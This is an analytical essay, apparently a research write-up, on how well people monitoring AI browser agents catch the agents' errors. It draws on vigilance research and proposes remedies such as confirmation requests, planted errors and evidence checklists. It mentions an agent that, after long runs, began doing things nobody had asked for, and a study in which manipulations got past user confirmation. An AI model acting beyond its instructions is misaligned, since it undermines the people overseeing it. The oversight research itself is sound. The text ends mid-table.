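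Checking less often is sometimes sensible, because each glance takes time from the user's own work and is less useful when the agent rarely makes mistakes. It becomes a problem when the user checks too little for how often the agent actually makes mistakes and how much harm a mistake could do. A user whose agent is comparing museum opening hours can reasonably look away for longer than one whose agent is buying a non-refundable room.

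### Watching a car drive itself

Like someone watching an AI agent, the driver of a partly automated car has to monitor the machine and take over if it misses something. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), the psychologist Eric Greenlee and colleagues had people watch for road hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. Detection fell steeply during the drive, and responses became slower. Participants also found the work demanding and stressful.

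Rice University (2019) publicised a second experiment, with 60 licensed drivers. The simulated car kept its lane at 60 miles per hour on a straight, foggy road, passing a car stopped at an intersection every two or four seconds. Some of the stopped cars were dangerous because they stuck out into the lane, and the automation could not detect these. Participants had to press a button on the steering wheel whenever they saw one. Each ten-minute period included 16 dangerous cars out of 300 at the faster rate, or 8 out of 150 at the slower rate.

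Most of the decline in detection came between the first and second ten minutes. Detections dropped by 20% from the first period to the last when cars came quickly and could be on either side of the road, and by 6% when they came slowly and alternated between left and right. The faster rate and the unpredictable positions both lowered detection throughout the drive, but the difference in how far detection fell was not statistically significant.

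The researchers concluded that the drivers were overloaded and had become worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that drivers became more reluctant to press the button as they learned that dangerous cars were rarer in the main drive (5.3%) than in practice (10%). False alarms fell along with hits, which is consistent with this. The researchers considered this possibility but decided it couldn't be the whole explanation because sensitivity had also declined. However, they measured sensitivity with A′, which a stricter criterion alone can lower.

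Greenlee told Rice that drivers need to stay alert and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening". The simulation is limited evidence for that claim, because each stopped car was visible for only a third of a second and drivers had to judge whether it protruded by 15 inches. Most hazards on a real road stay in view longer, as does a wrong date in a booking form. A payment page that flashes past during an agent session might be closer to the simulated task.

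Neither experiment included people driving an ordinary car, so neither shows that automation made the decline worse. Visual Expert, a human factors website, cites a 2022 study by Greenlee and two colleagues as evidence that the effects are larger in automated cars than in conventional ones. It suggests this is because drivers of automated cars seldom need to intervene. Browser agents also leave the user with little to do between approvals, so they might have the same effect.

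Most agent users are more like a driver who has something else to do. In a driving-simulator study in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (Prendez, 2026), people took part in a virtual meeting while the car drove itself, and then had to take control. How much they looked at the meeting was the main physiological predictor of their vigilance at the takeover. Their driving experience, workload and susceptibility to distraction also mattered. They responded significantly faster to an urgent, emergency-style warning than to a milder warning about a planned takeover.

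Prendez, like Molloy and Parasuraman, measured the response to a single critical event, but in Prendez's study the car warned the driver. An agent that has chosen April by mistake has not detected the mistake, so it has no basis for warning the user. The result is therefore more relevant to how an agent should ask for approval than to whether a user would spot the wrong month unprompted.

### Supervising drones for hours

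Drone operators supervise for longer than most laboratory volunteers and often divide their attention among several kinds of work. In one simulation, 131 students looked after four drones for two hours. Two of their tasks involved checking the automation's decisions. In the easier one, they counted green diamonds on a map and either confirmed the number the software had highlighted or chose another. In the harder one, they checked whether the software had correctly marked enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from friendly ones, and then authorised or refused a strike.

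Each student received 60 cases of each task. For about half the students, the software was right 60% of the time, so it made about 24 wrong recommendations per task. For the rest, it was right 87% of the time and made about 8.

On the easier task, accuracy dipped at times during the first hour but was mostly back to its starting level in the second. On the harder task, students with the less reliable software held steady for about 45 minutes and then got worse over the next hour. Just before the last 15 minutes, the drop had an effect size of about 2, where 0.8 counts as large. Accuracy then returned to its original level. Students with the more reliable software had a smaller and shorter decline.

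The decline came much later than in Teichner's curves. The students also answered messages, watched for unidentified aircraft and checked warning lights, and this variety may have delayed the decline. They rated the workload at only 32 to 40 out of 100. They could see on a map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and their recovery at the end suggests that they could still do the task well but had been making less effort.

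On the tank task, the students agreed with the software's recommendations less as time went on, especially when the software was unreliable. They relied on it too much at first and too little by the end. Fatigue could have led them to ignore its advice because evaluating it was extra work. A company that watches its approval rate for signs of complacency might miss this kind of decline, because tired users could reject more of an agent's good actions.

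The setup is more like answering an agent's confirmation requests than watching its live view, since every recommendation needed a response. Some recommendations timed out if the students didn't answer within 20 or 30 seconds, and the students let more time out after the first 45 minutes. An agent that waits indefinitely for approval avoids that particular failure.

Operators with even less to do spend much of their time on other things. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) studied people who supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours and were needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time and became less able to keep their attention on the task. But according to the abstract, their reaction times to system-generated events generally decreased, which would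 mean they got faster.

The highest scorer was the most attentive, but the person in second place scored only 1% lower despite being distracted almost a third of the time. He switched between the simulation and other activities and returned often enough to help when needed. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the session. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, people checked their phones, read books and got up for snacks.

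MIT News also reports that participants performed better with a little distraction. Some people evidently managed their distractions well, but the experiment can't establish that distraction helped them, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to be distracted. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a master's thesis supervised by Cummings on what appears to be the same experiment, Hart (2010) instead found that people who paid more direct attention tended to perform better.

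Participants also kept busy 11% of the time, though the simulation needed their input only 5% of the time. Hart found that busier people were better at searching for and destroying targets but interfered with the automation's tracking of those targets. Similarly, a user who keeps stopping an agent to fix small things might catch more errors but also cause a few, for instance by changing a filter the agent had already set.

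Frequent switching worked for the drone operators partly because the system alerted them to many of the events that needed attention. In a follow-up, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) tested people with and without added alerts in two four-hour sessions. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but perhaps not those who could stay focused. An agent can alert the user when it needs a password, but it can't alert them to a mistake it hasn't recognised, so a user who switches away may not see the mistake until the agent has already booked the room.

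### Hancock's objection and Warm's answer

The drone results could mean that watchers lose an ability or simply that they respond to a dull job. In *In Search of Vigilance*, Hancock (2013) argues that detection falls because people adapt sensibly to poor conditions forced on them. He thinks this compulsion also helps explain why long watches are stressful. He says designers are responsible for improving the situation and should remove the need for people to keep such watches at all.

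Joel Warm, a psychologist who studied vigilance for decades, had already given a reason to think the problem extends beyond the laboratory. Automation leaves people supervising processes they used to control, however well designed the display. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes the same change and lists industrial inspection, robotic manufacturing and air traffic control among the jobs that depend on vigilance. Warm also argued that watching is hard mental work, which fits the stress that people report afterwards.

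Hancock and Warm agree that long watches are unpleasant and that people shouldn't be blamed for failing at them, but they disagree about how much a better display could help. If Hancock is right, detection should stay steady when the scene is realistic and the watcher has some control. If Warm is right, detection should decline whenever automation leaves a person to watch for rare failures.

The driving simulations count against the strongest form of Hancock's view, because people's vigilance declined even when they were watching a moving road. But the researchers took away participants' phones and watches, didn't tell them how long the drive would last, and showed them identical grey cars one after another. Hancock could fairly object that this was still a laboratory vigilance task.

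Drone simulations by Warm's own group offer a better test. In 2005, the group found that participants got worse at detecting threat warnings during a session of about half an hour. In a follow-up two years later, participants could use the mouse to destroy the threats they spotted, and the decline disappeared. Having something useful to do about a threat apparently helped, as Hancock would expect. The recovery at the end of the two-hour simulation also fits his view, since a worn-out ability should not return without rest.

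In the flight simulation, people monitored the automation very efficiently when that was their only task, which is hard to explain if supervising a machine is enough to cause a decline. They did much worse when they had other work and the automation was consistent, so the monitoring display can't have been the whole problem.

Warm seems right that automation can cause a vigilance decrement even when people watch richer displays than those in the early experiments. But the size of the decrement varies too much with the watcher's role to be a fixed effect of supervising machines. Hancock's argument applies most directly to OpenAI's old watch mode, which required people to watch but gave them nothing else to do.

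### When the watcher can leave

Unlike the participants in these studies, most people who watch a browser agent chose the task, know what they want from it, and can leave.

If being made to watch is part of the problem, choosing the task should help. The user also benefits from catching an error, as did the participants who could destroy threats. Taking over from the agent is a more substantial action than pressing a button on a steering wheel, and it can save the booking. But the user chose to go to Porto and may not have wanted to watch an agent fill in forms, so watching could still feel like a chore.

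Users also need less instruction. The drivers had to learn from four minutes of practice which cars counted as dangerous, while the Porto user already knows the right dates. But the drivers saw many hazards during practice and got feedback on every response. A new user may never have seen an agent make a mistake and might expect it to fail obviously, such as by crashing, rather than by booking a suitable room for the wrong month.

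A decline is harder to measure when people are free to stop watching. Suppose 100 people watch their agents at first and catch 80% of the errors. Half an hour later, 60 of them have switched to other tabs and the remaining 40 catch 75%. A researcher who tested only those 40 would report a fall of five percentage points. Across all 100 users, the share of errors caught would have fallen to 30%, because the people who left catch none. Those who stayed may also be unusually patient or worried about the task, so their results would be a poor guide to how long the others could have kept watching.

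## Whether short sessions escape the decline

Mackworth's participants watched for two hours, but an agent can book a hotel in minutes. If detection takes a quarter of an hour to fall noticeably, someone who watches a single booking should show little vigilance decrement. Researchers have timed browser agents and recorded what people do while coding and video agents work, but they still have to infer from laboratory tests how fast attention fades and recovers in such short sessions.

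### How long a browser agent takes

For *FP-Agent* (2026), researchers built web pages for three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and using a forum. The agents typically finished within three minutes, though one took up to ten minutes to book the flight.

Agents tend to take longer on real websites. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as placing orders and making appointments, and stopped each run after 30 minutes. The median run lasted 3 to 29 minutes, depending on the model. The 3-minute figure is misleading because that model often gave up after a few actions. Successful runs typically took 5 to 18 minutes. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a median of about ten minutes and 61 browser actions, or roughly six actions a minute, which is close to the pace in Guo and colleagues' study.

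*CAP* (2026), a benchmark of harder tasks that involve three websites on average, reports a similar spread for five commercial browser agents. Two averaged under 2 minutes per task, two took 5 to 7 minutes, and one took 22. The two fastest also completed the least of their tasks. Agents averaged 0.11 out of 1 on selecting a range of dates, one of the operations they did worst, so the April booking is a realistic mistake. These agents date from late 2025 and early 2026. Newer ones may work faster, but users may also give them longer jobs.

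People needed a median of 4.4 minutes per task in *ClawBench*. Watching Sonnet 4.6 from start to finish would often have taken twice as long as doing the task by hand, which is a good reason for the viewer to look away. On the harder *CAP* tasks, people averaged 16 minutes and most of the agents were faster.

Coding agents provide much more data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent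 returns to expertise* (2026). Four turns of median length add up to about three minutes of work, with a pause after each while the user decides what to ask for next.

These data cover coding turns, not browser sessions, and Anthropic did not measure how long anyone watched. They still suggest that 45-minute runs are rare, even in a product whose users are used to delegating.

### How much of that time people watch

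In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily for coding, research, design and similar work. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agents' running accounts of their work hard to follow, and 11 also switched to other work while they waited.

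The researchers then observed 16 people building web tools or making videos with agents. In the half of the study that used the agents' ordinary interfaces, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs. The true share of time away was higher, because the 35% excludes time in other programs. Participants who stayed on the tab were not always watching it. One kept the agent on screen but picked up a phone, which a check for an open page would not have detected.

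Developers in another study watched even less. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. The developers rarely monitored an agent in real time. Most never deliberately read its reasoning, and when they did look, they skimmed. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. They put most of their effort into checking the finished code.

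The two sets of interviews are hard to reconcile, though "often" and "rarely" are vague enough to cover some of the same behaviour. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that their participants had little need to watch because they split their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. Developers can also test code after the agent has written it, whereas checking a non-refundable room booking afterwards is too late, so browser users may watch more closely than developers do.

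Interruptions are indirect evidence that people are paying some attention. New users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though they also let it act without approval more often. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. About a third of interruptions supplied missing information or a correction, which fits that reading. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, but a user can notice a delay without following the work.

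The decrement depends on the longest stretch of unbroken watching, which can be much shorter than the agent's run. A user who checks email twice during a ten-minute booking never watches for ten minutes at a time. That user may avoid the decrement but miss whatever happens on the page while checking email.

### Average detection over a session

The classic vigilance curves are the best evidence that short sessions escape the decline. Teichner estimated that half of the eventual loss in detection occurs in the first 15 minutes. If that is right, detection stays near its starting level for most of a five-minute session.

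A simple model shows how much difference the length makes. Suppose detection starts at D₀ = 85% and falls exponentially towards D∞ = 70%, with a time constant τ of 15 minutes. After one time constant, about 37% of the eventual fall is still to come. If errors are equally likely at every moment of a session lasting T minutes, the average share that the user detects is

average = D∞ + (D₀ − D∞)(τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))

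All three parameters are assumptions, since nobody has fitted such a curve to people watching agents. Teichner's average curve would have a somewhat longer time constant of about 22 minutes and a total loss of 10 points instead of 15. The last two columns of the table use a time constant of only 3 minutes to represent a task on which people decline quickly.

| Length of session | Average (τ = 15) | At the end (τ = 15) | Average (τ = 3) | At the end (τ = 3) |
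|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5 minutes** | 82.8% | 80.7% | 77.3% | 72.8% |
| **10 minutes** | 80.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 70.5% |
| **30 minutes** | 76.5% | 72.0% | 71.5% | 70.0% |
| **2 hours** | 71.9% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

With the slower decline, a user who watches for five minutes loses only about two points on average, compared with 13 over two hours. With the faster decline, the same user loses nearly eight points, more than half of the maximum. The safety of short sessions therefore depends mainly on how fast detection falls in the first few minutes.

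The classic studies are weak evidence on whether short sessions escape the decline. They reported performance in long blocks, which Teichner criticized, and an entire hotel booking would fit inside the first one. Hemmerich and colleagues complain that many studies still report only one average for the whole task.

The average also overstates the watcher's chance of catching an error at the most important moment if that moment comes last. In a booking, the agent normally submits the payment or reservation at the end. In the ten-minute session with the slower decline, detection averages 80.9% but has fallen to 77.7% by the final click. Errors may also become more common late in a long run. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent had accumulated so much context that it started doing things nobody had asked for. If other agents behave this way, they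 will make many of their mistakes when the user is least likely to notice.

### Tests that produce a decline within minutes

In some laboratory tasks, performance declines long before the half-hour mark. In 1983, Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang found that sensitivity fell within about five minutes on the blurred-digit task described earlier. They attributed the rapid loss to the blurring.

Temple and colleagues built a 12-minute computerised test, described in *The Effects of Signal Salience and Caffeine on Performance, Workload, and Stress* (2000). The test reproduced the decrement seen in tasks lasting half an hour or more, and participants found it just as demanding and stressful. As in the longer tasks, performance depended on how clearly the signal stood out, and caffeine improved it. A short watch can evidently cause the same problems as a long one if the task is hard enough.

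The psychomotor vigilance task, which researchers introduced in 1985 to study sleep loss, usually lasts ten minutes or less and involves no difficult judgement. A timer appears at unpredictable moments and the person presses a key as quickly as possible to stop it. Klein and Feltmate report that in a newer test with similar trials, people's responses became slower and more variable over the session, and a growing share took too long. In the usual version, a response counts as a lapse if it takes at least half a second. (This is a narrower meaning than a period of not taking in the display, since a person can respond slowly while looking straight at the timer.)

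Hemmerich and colleagues say this task measures arousal vigilance, which they distinguish from executive vigilance, the ability to decide whether an event is one of the rare ones that matter. A user needs executive vigilance to recognise that April is the wrong month and arousal vigilance to stop the agent promptly. A delay of a few hundred milliseconds would rarely matter for an agent that takes a step every ten or twelve seconds, but it could if the agent is about to press "Pay".

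An agent's screen has few of the features that make the other tests hard. Blurred digits are difficult to identify even for someone who is concentrating, and a fast stream of events leaves no time to recover from a moment's inattention. In contrast, the month in a booking form is legible and may stay in view for several steps. A live view is most like those tests when the video is grainy, the user is watching on a phone, or the agent fills in a whole form within a few seconds.

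Short vigilance tests are also subject to a selection effect. Researchers wanted them partly because children and people with brain injuries can't be expected to sit through long ones, so they had good reason to adopt tasks that produced a decline quickly and drop those that didn't. These tests show that attention can fail within minutes, but they are a poor guide to how often it does so in other tasks. The security task, with its readable numbers, also lasted 12 minutes but produced almost no decline.

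Legible text may not be enough to prevent a rapid decline, though. Hits fell steeply within 12 minutes in the other number task mentioned earlier, where signals were much rarer. Watching an agent does resemble laboratory tasks in that signals are rare.

Part of such a fall may come from learning how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies. Participants at first reported more signals than there were, and over the session their reports dropped towards the true number. Craig concluded that this adjustment was a major contributor to the decline in detection.

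If Craig is right, the decline may depend more on how many events a person has seen than on how long they have watched. A 12-minute test with an event every 1.5 seconds contains 480 events. An agent taking five steps a minute would need 96 minutes to show its user as many, or nearly ten sessions of ten minutes each. The user's performance could therefore decline about as much as a laboratory volunteer's, but over a month of bookings. It would look flat within each session but start slightly lower than in the one before.

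### What a break restores

Splitting a long watch into short sessions helps only if the watcher recovers in between. Norman Mackworth's participants recovered at least partly after a half-hour break. In a 1958 experiment by McCormack, people responded more slowly as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on. They sped up again after an interruption at 40 minutes, and a longer interruption helped more.

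Much shorter breaks can also work if they come often enough. Klein and Feltmate report that in Jenkins's clock-and-light experiment, described earlier, a second group had a 30-second interruption every five minutes. Detection fell and responses slowed much less in this group. The interruptions took up less than a tenth of the session.

This is the most encouraging result for people who watch agents, because their sessions often have a similar rhythm. A user who watches for a few minutes, answers a question from the agent and then watches again takes frequent breaks from watching without planning them. But Jenkins's participants could miss a signal during an interruption only if the clock kept running. An agent usually keeps running while its user looks away, so during a 30-second rest the user could miss the agent selecting the wrong dates.

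Ariga and Lleras argued in 2011 that people can avoid the decline without resting. In their experiment, participants looked for occasional short lines on a screen. Some also had to remember a few digits and respond on the rare occasions when one appeared. Detection declined among participants who only watched for lines, but not among those who also had the digit task. Ariga and Lleras concluded that a goal weakens under constant attention, and that briefly setting it aside and returning to it keeps it active.

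Later results cast doubt on this. Helton and Russell tested the idea in 2012 and found that brief mental breaks of this kind did not reliably keep people focused. In 2015, they compared different ways of interrupting a vigilance task and found that people performed best afterwards if they had rested. This fits better with the theory that watching uses up mental resources, although a rest could also help by relieving boredom. This criticism does not apply to the Jenkins result, because his participants stopped for 30 seconds at a time, far longer than it takes to recognise a digit.

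The type of break matters because agent users seldom rest between sessions. While they waited, participants in the study by Pu and colleagues answered work messages, caught up on email, reviewed their calendars and shopped for presents. Most of these activities involve more reading on the same screen. They might relieve the monotony, but if Helton and Russell are right, they will restore less vigilance than getting up for a coffee.

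Hemmerich and colleagues say that rest periods restore vigilance fully or partly. Whether recovery is full or partial matters to someone who runs one agent task after another. If sessions last five minutes, detection follows the slower decline from the table, and each gap restores half of the detection lost so far, the user will eventually start each session at about 82% instead of 85%. If each gap restores only a quarter of the loss, the starting level settles at about 78%, which is lower than where a fresh user would finish a single session. These recovery rates are invented, but they show how losses can build up over a day of short sessions, as they do during a long watch.

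A person may not be fresh even at the start of the day's first session. Vigilance varies with the time of day, and lack of sleep makes the decrement worse. The reaction test can show the effects of a bad night's sleep in as little as three minutes. A tired person booking a trip late in the evening might therefore respond slowly from the first page, even if the agent finishes quickly.

Rest also doesn't correct a strict criterion or complacency, which can affect a user from the first minute of a session. For most single bookings, the vigilance decrement is therefore probably the smaller problem. Suppose errors are so rare that a fresh user catches only 44% of them, the figure calculated earlier for Operator's error rate without safeguards. If detection falls by the same proportion as in the five-minute session with the slower decline, the user will catch about 43% on average. That means missing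 57 errors in every 100, compared with 56 if there were no decline.

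## Ways to help a watcher catch errors

During a single short booking, a remedy that only slowed the vigilance decrement would help the user catch about one more error in a hundred. Larger gains have to come from changing what users expect, how readily they step in and how they check. The remedy also has to address the reason the user misses errors.

Psychologists tested most of these remedies on people watching lamps, clock hands or X-ray images, so it is an inference that they would also help people watching an agent's live browser screen. Studies of people overseeing browser agents have looked at requests for confirmation and displays that organise evidence for checking.

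### Phone calls, visits and scores

In one version of Norman Mackworth's experiment, participants watched the clock for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. According to Shalev, waiting for the call lowered performance overall, but detection rose sharply once the message arrived.

The phone call's benefit is hard to reconcile with Mackworth's other finding, that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate classify the call as a salient interruption, which suggests that the ringing helped more than the words. Timing may also have mattered, because participants heard about the danger zone in a briefing, whereas the call came after an hour of watching, when their attention had probably begun to lapse.

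In a live view, a sound or message that interrupts the watch would be the equivalent of the call. A standing reminder to monitor the agent, like those on the companies' help pages, is closer to the urging that failed. But Mackworth's participants got only one call in two hours. Users would soon stop noticing a chime that sounded every two minutes, and they may pay less attention to the page while listening for it.

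Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, describe 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees. The trainees watched a ring of 20 red lamps that lit up in turn, and reported when one failed to light. In one experiment, a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited some of the trainees about four times each during a 135-minute watch and pointed out missed signals. These trainees detected more signals throughout the watch than those who had no visits, although detection fell in both groups. Each visit combined an interruption, feedback and the pressure of a superior's presence, so the experiment can't show which of these helped.

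Trainees who earned 20 cents for each signal they detected, and lost 20 cents for each one they missed, did better than unpaid trainees for only the first 20 minutes. Once the payments stopped, they did worse than the unpaid group for most of the next session. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) suggests that continuous payment may become less effective because there is less and less left to win. If so, an agent's user should stay motivated for longer, because the cost of a wrong booking doesn't shrink as the agent approaches the payment page.

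Performance feedback has a better record, but the results are mixed. Bergum and Lehr showed trainees a green light for each hit and a red light for each miss, and found no significant improvement. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* includes a much larger experiment, in which 595 students looked for zeros among normal and backward Ds for nine minutes. The task had five blocks, each followed by a ten-second pause for all students, and about half saw a score based on their hits and false alarms. Without scores, d′ fell by about 0.17 from one block to the next, or nearly 0.7 over the whole task. With scores, it fell by about 0.03 per block. The scores raised hits by about six percentage points on average and lowered false alarms by about one, so the improvement didn't come merely from a greater willingness to press the key.

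The same article lists four earlier studies in which feedback did not help. It also lists three in which even false feedback, unrelated to people's performance, helped. Feedback must therefore work partly by keeping people engaged, which would reduce lapses, not only by teaching them what to look for.

Feedback can also backfire when errors are rare. In the searches that Caruso and colleagues pooled, feedback after every display was associated with a stricter criterion for reporting a target. A live view should therefore point out misses without congratulating the user on every correct screen. Since the agent can't recognise its own mistake, this feedback would have to come later, for instance when the user cancels the booking. The software could then replay the moment when the wrong date first appeared and show how long it stayed on the screen.

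### Planted errors

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

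*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research showing that detection rates rose at airports that adopted a system of planted targets, compared with airports that did not, and that screeners said it made the work more engaging. These airports may differ in other ways too, so controlled experiments are better evidence. The article's experiments suggest that planted targets help mainly by making people believe that targets are more common. Feedback on the planted targets helped further but was not essential. The article still recommends telling people immediately when they miss one, so that they see it and revise their expectations.

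If planted errors work by making watchers expect more errors, they should make watchers less strict, which raises both hits and false alarms. The improved agent in the earlier calculation makes 13 errors in 1,000 tasks of seven steps each, and a user with a d′ of 2.68 who tries to minimise their own mistakes will catch two of them. Planting another 117 errors would make errors as common on the screen as they were with the worse agent, and the user's best criterion would fall accordingly.

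| Per 1,000 tasks | No planted errors | 117 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Real errors caught, out of 13** | 2 | 6 |
| **False alarms** | 1 | 16 |
| **Stops for planted errors** | 0 | 52 |

The user catches four more real errors but is interrupted 67 more times. That might be worthwhile when a missed error would send a payment to the wrong person, but few people would accept it for grocery orders.

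The benefit may also be limited to the kind of error planted. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which people searched for two types of target, and their success with each depended on how common it was. Screeners look for liquids and narcotics as well as weapons, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* points out, so planting a gun may do little to help them detect liquids. Similarly, planting wrong months might not help a user notice an email addressed to the wrong person.

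Adding events that nobody could mistake for real signals doesn't seem to help. Bergum and Lehr had some trainees respond to an additional light or a loud tone 6 or 12 times an hour. These trainees detected slightly fewer real signals than the control group, though the difference was not significant. Planted errors may also be no better than simpler remedies. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, an experiment on screening for a disease with an incidence of about 0.1%, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

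Staging an error is much harder in a user's real account than in an X-ray image, where a gun can be added to the picture without changing the passenger's bag. If an agent deliberately selected April instead of March on the hotel's site and the user missed it, the software would have to reverse the choice before the next click, and the March room might be gone by then. The software could instead draw a false date over the streamed picture. This would leave the booking alone, but a user who took over would find a different date on the page and might reasonably stop trusting the live view.

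Practice on a copy of a hotel site would avoid both problems, though users would know that nothing was at stake. The fake errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, and a false date in a slightly different typeface would teach users to look for the typeface instead of checking the date.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting errors for people who oversee agents to catch, and suggests that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. The article does not test this method. The method would be most practical in a company whose staff review agents' work in test accounts and know that some of the errors are deliberate.

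### Checking that someone is there

OpenAI's watch mode paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page, which kept the agent from carrying on in someone's email after they had walked away. It didn't directly affect the user's sensitivity or criterion, and it could detect a lapse in attention only if the user also became inactive or left. A user can keep the tab open and move the mouse without evaluating the screen, and someone who is carefully reading a cancellation policy may not touch the mouse at all.

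Some trains have devices to check that the driver is vigilant, such as a pedal or handle that the driver must keep operating, or a signal that the driver must acknowledge at intervals. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which drivers learned to answer these devices automatically. They could keep responding correctly even when physiological measurements showed that their vigilance had fallen.

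Bosch and colleagues also tested 14 professional drivers in a simulator. Each drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a demanding memory task and then drove for another 15 minutes. Average sleepiness rose from 3.2 to 5.5 on a nine-point scale, but the average number of missed reminders from the device barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.43. The researchers concluded that the device becomes insensitive once drivers respond to it automatically.

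Their data only weakly support this. None of the differences was statistically significant, and drivers responded to targets beside the track slightly faster on the second drive, possibly because of practice. The drivers may have felt sleepier but stayed just as vigilant, in which case the device had no decline to detect. The earlier research is more convincing because it found a decline that did not show in the drivers' responses.

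Users would probably come to press a button labelled "I'm still watching" out of habit too. A better check would ask for something that changes from session to session, such as the month the agent has selected. Users would have to read the month to answer, which would give them a chance to notice if it is wrong. This suggestion follows from the railway findings and still needs to be tested with people watching agents.

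### Asking before a consequential step

Requests for confirmation let a person make a few judgements at chosen moments instead of watching continuously. They can also end a lapse in attention. In a study by Tang and colleagues, people who watched recordings of Operator almost always examined its actions when it prompted them to.

Confirmations also give users more reason to suspect each screen they judge, because errors are less rare among those screens. At Operator's early error rate without safeguards, about one step in 54 introduced an error, but 13 tasks in 100 contained one. Suppose the agent asks for confirmation once per task, with any error still visible. A user with a d′ of 2.68 who minimises mistakes would catch 74% of errors by judging only the confirmations, compared with 44% by judging every step. In both cases, the user would raise fewer than two false alarms per 100 tasks.

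Confirmation requests can help only if the agent makes them. In OpenAI's January 2025 test, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. The o3 version reached 94% that May, and OpenAI reported that this version asked before every financial transaction in the test. The cases it missed must therefore have involved other actions, such as sending a message. It would probably have asked before paying for a hotel, but it might not have asked before reserving a room without prepayment.

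If an agent asks for confirmation 92% of the time, and users catch 74% of errors when it asks and none when it doesn't, they catch 68% overall. Raising the confirmation rate to 94% adds between one and two percentage points. Improving users' judgement so that they catch 85% of errors when asked adds about ten. OpenAI's estimate that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90% therefore looks optimistic. If it applies to a similar mix of actions, users would have to catch about 98% of mistakes when asked, and OpenAI doesn't describe any test of how often they catch them.

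The participants in Tang and colleagues' study fell well short of that, letting through nearly half of the manipulations that Operator, working unsupervised, had referred to the user. People can evidently examine an action without finding what is wrong with it. Tang and colleagues warn of "blind approvals" and recommend that each request show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and any suspicious features it found. One participant wanted to see the top three choices before confirming one.

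Users who have learned to wait for an alert are worse off when it fails to appear. In the first experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent assumed that the family visiting the Seattle Aquarium did not live in Washington state, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed. The agent asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching when it made the assumption. Someone who had left the agent to ask when it needed help would not have been watching, so they would have depended on the agent to ask.

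More frequent requests would leave fewer gaps, but people who approve one harmless step after another may stop reading, much as train drivers answer their devices automatically. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this "approval fatigue". It recommends setting limits within which the agent can act alone, so that it saves requests for decisions that need a person. For the Porto booking, one request before the reservation, showing the chosen dates beside the requested ones, would probably be more useful than ten along the way.

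### Making errors easier to locate

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested whether a better display helps people find errors in a browser agent's finished work. Their February 2026 study is the most direct evidence on this remedy, but participants did not watch the agent live in any of its tests of new displays.

They first compared three summaries of what the agent had done: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The Porto user could make the same mistake, since a competent assistant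 would also open a calendar, choose two nights and sort the hotels.

The researchers then built a fuller version of the checklist. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and users could click a requirement to see the evidence highlighted in the text log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the agent's ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong. The error counts below are calculated from the reported averages.

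| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers caught** | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
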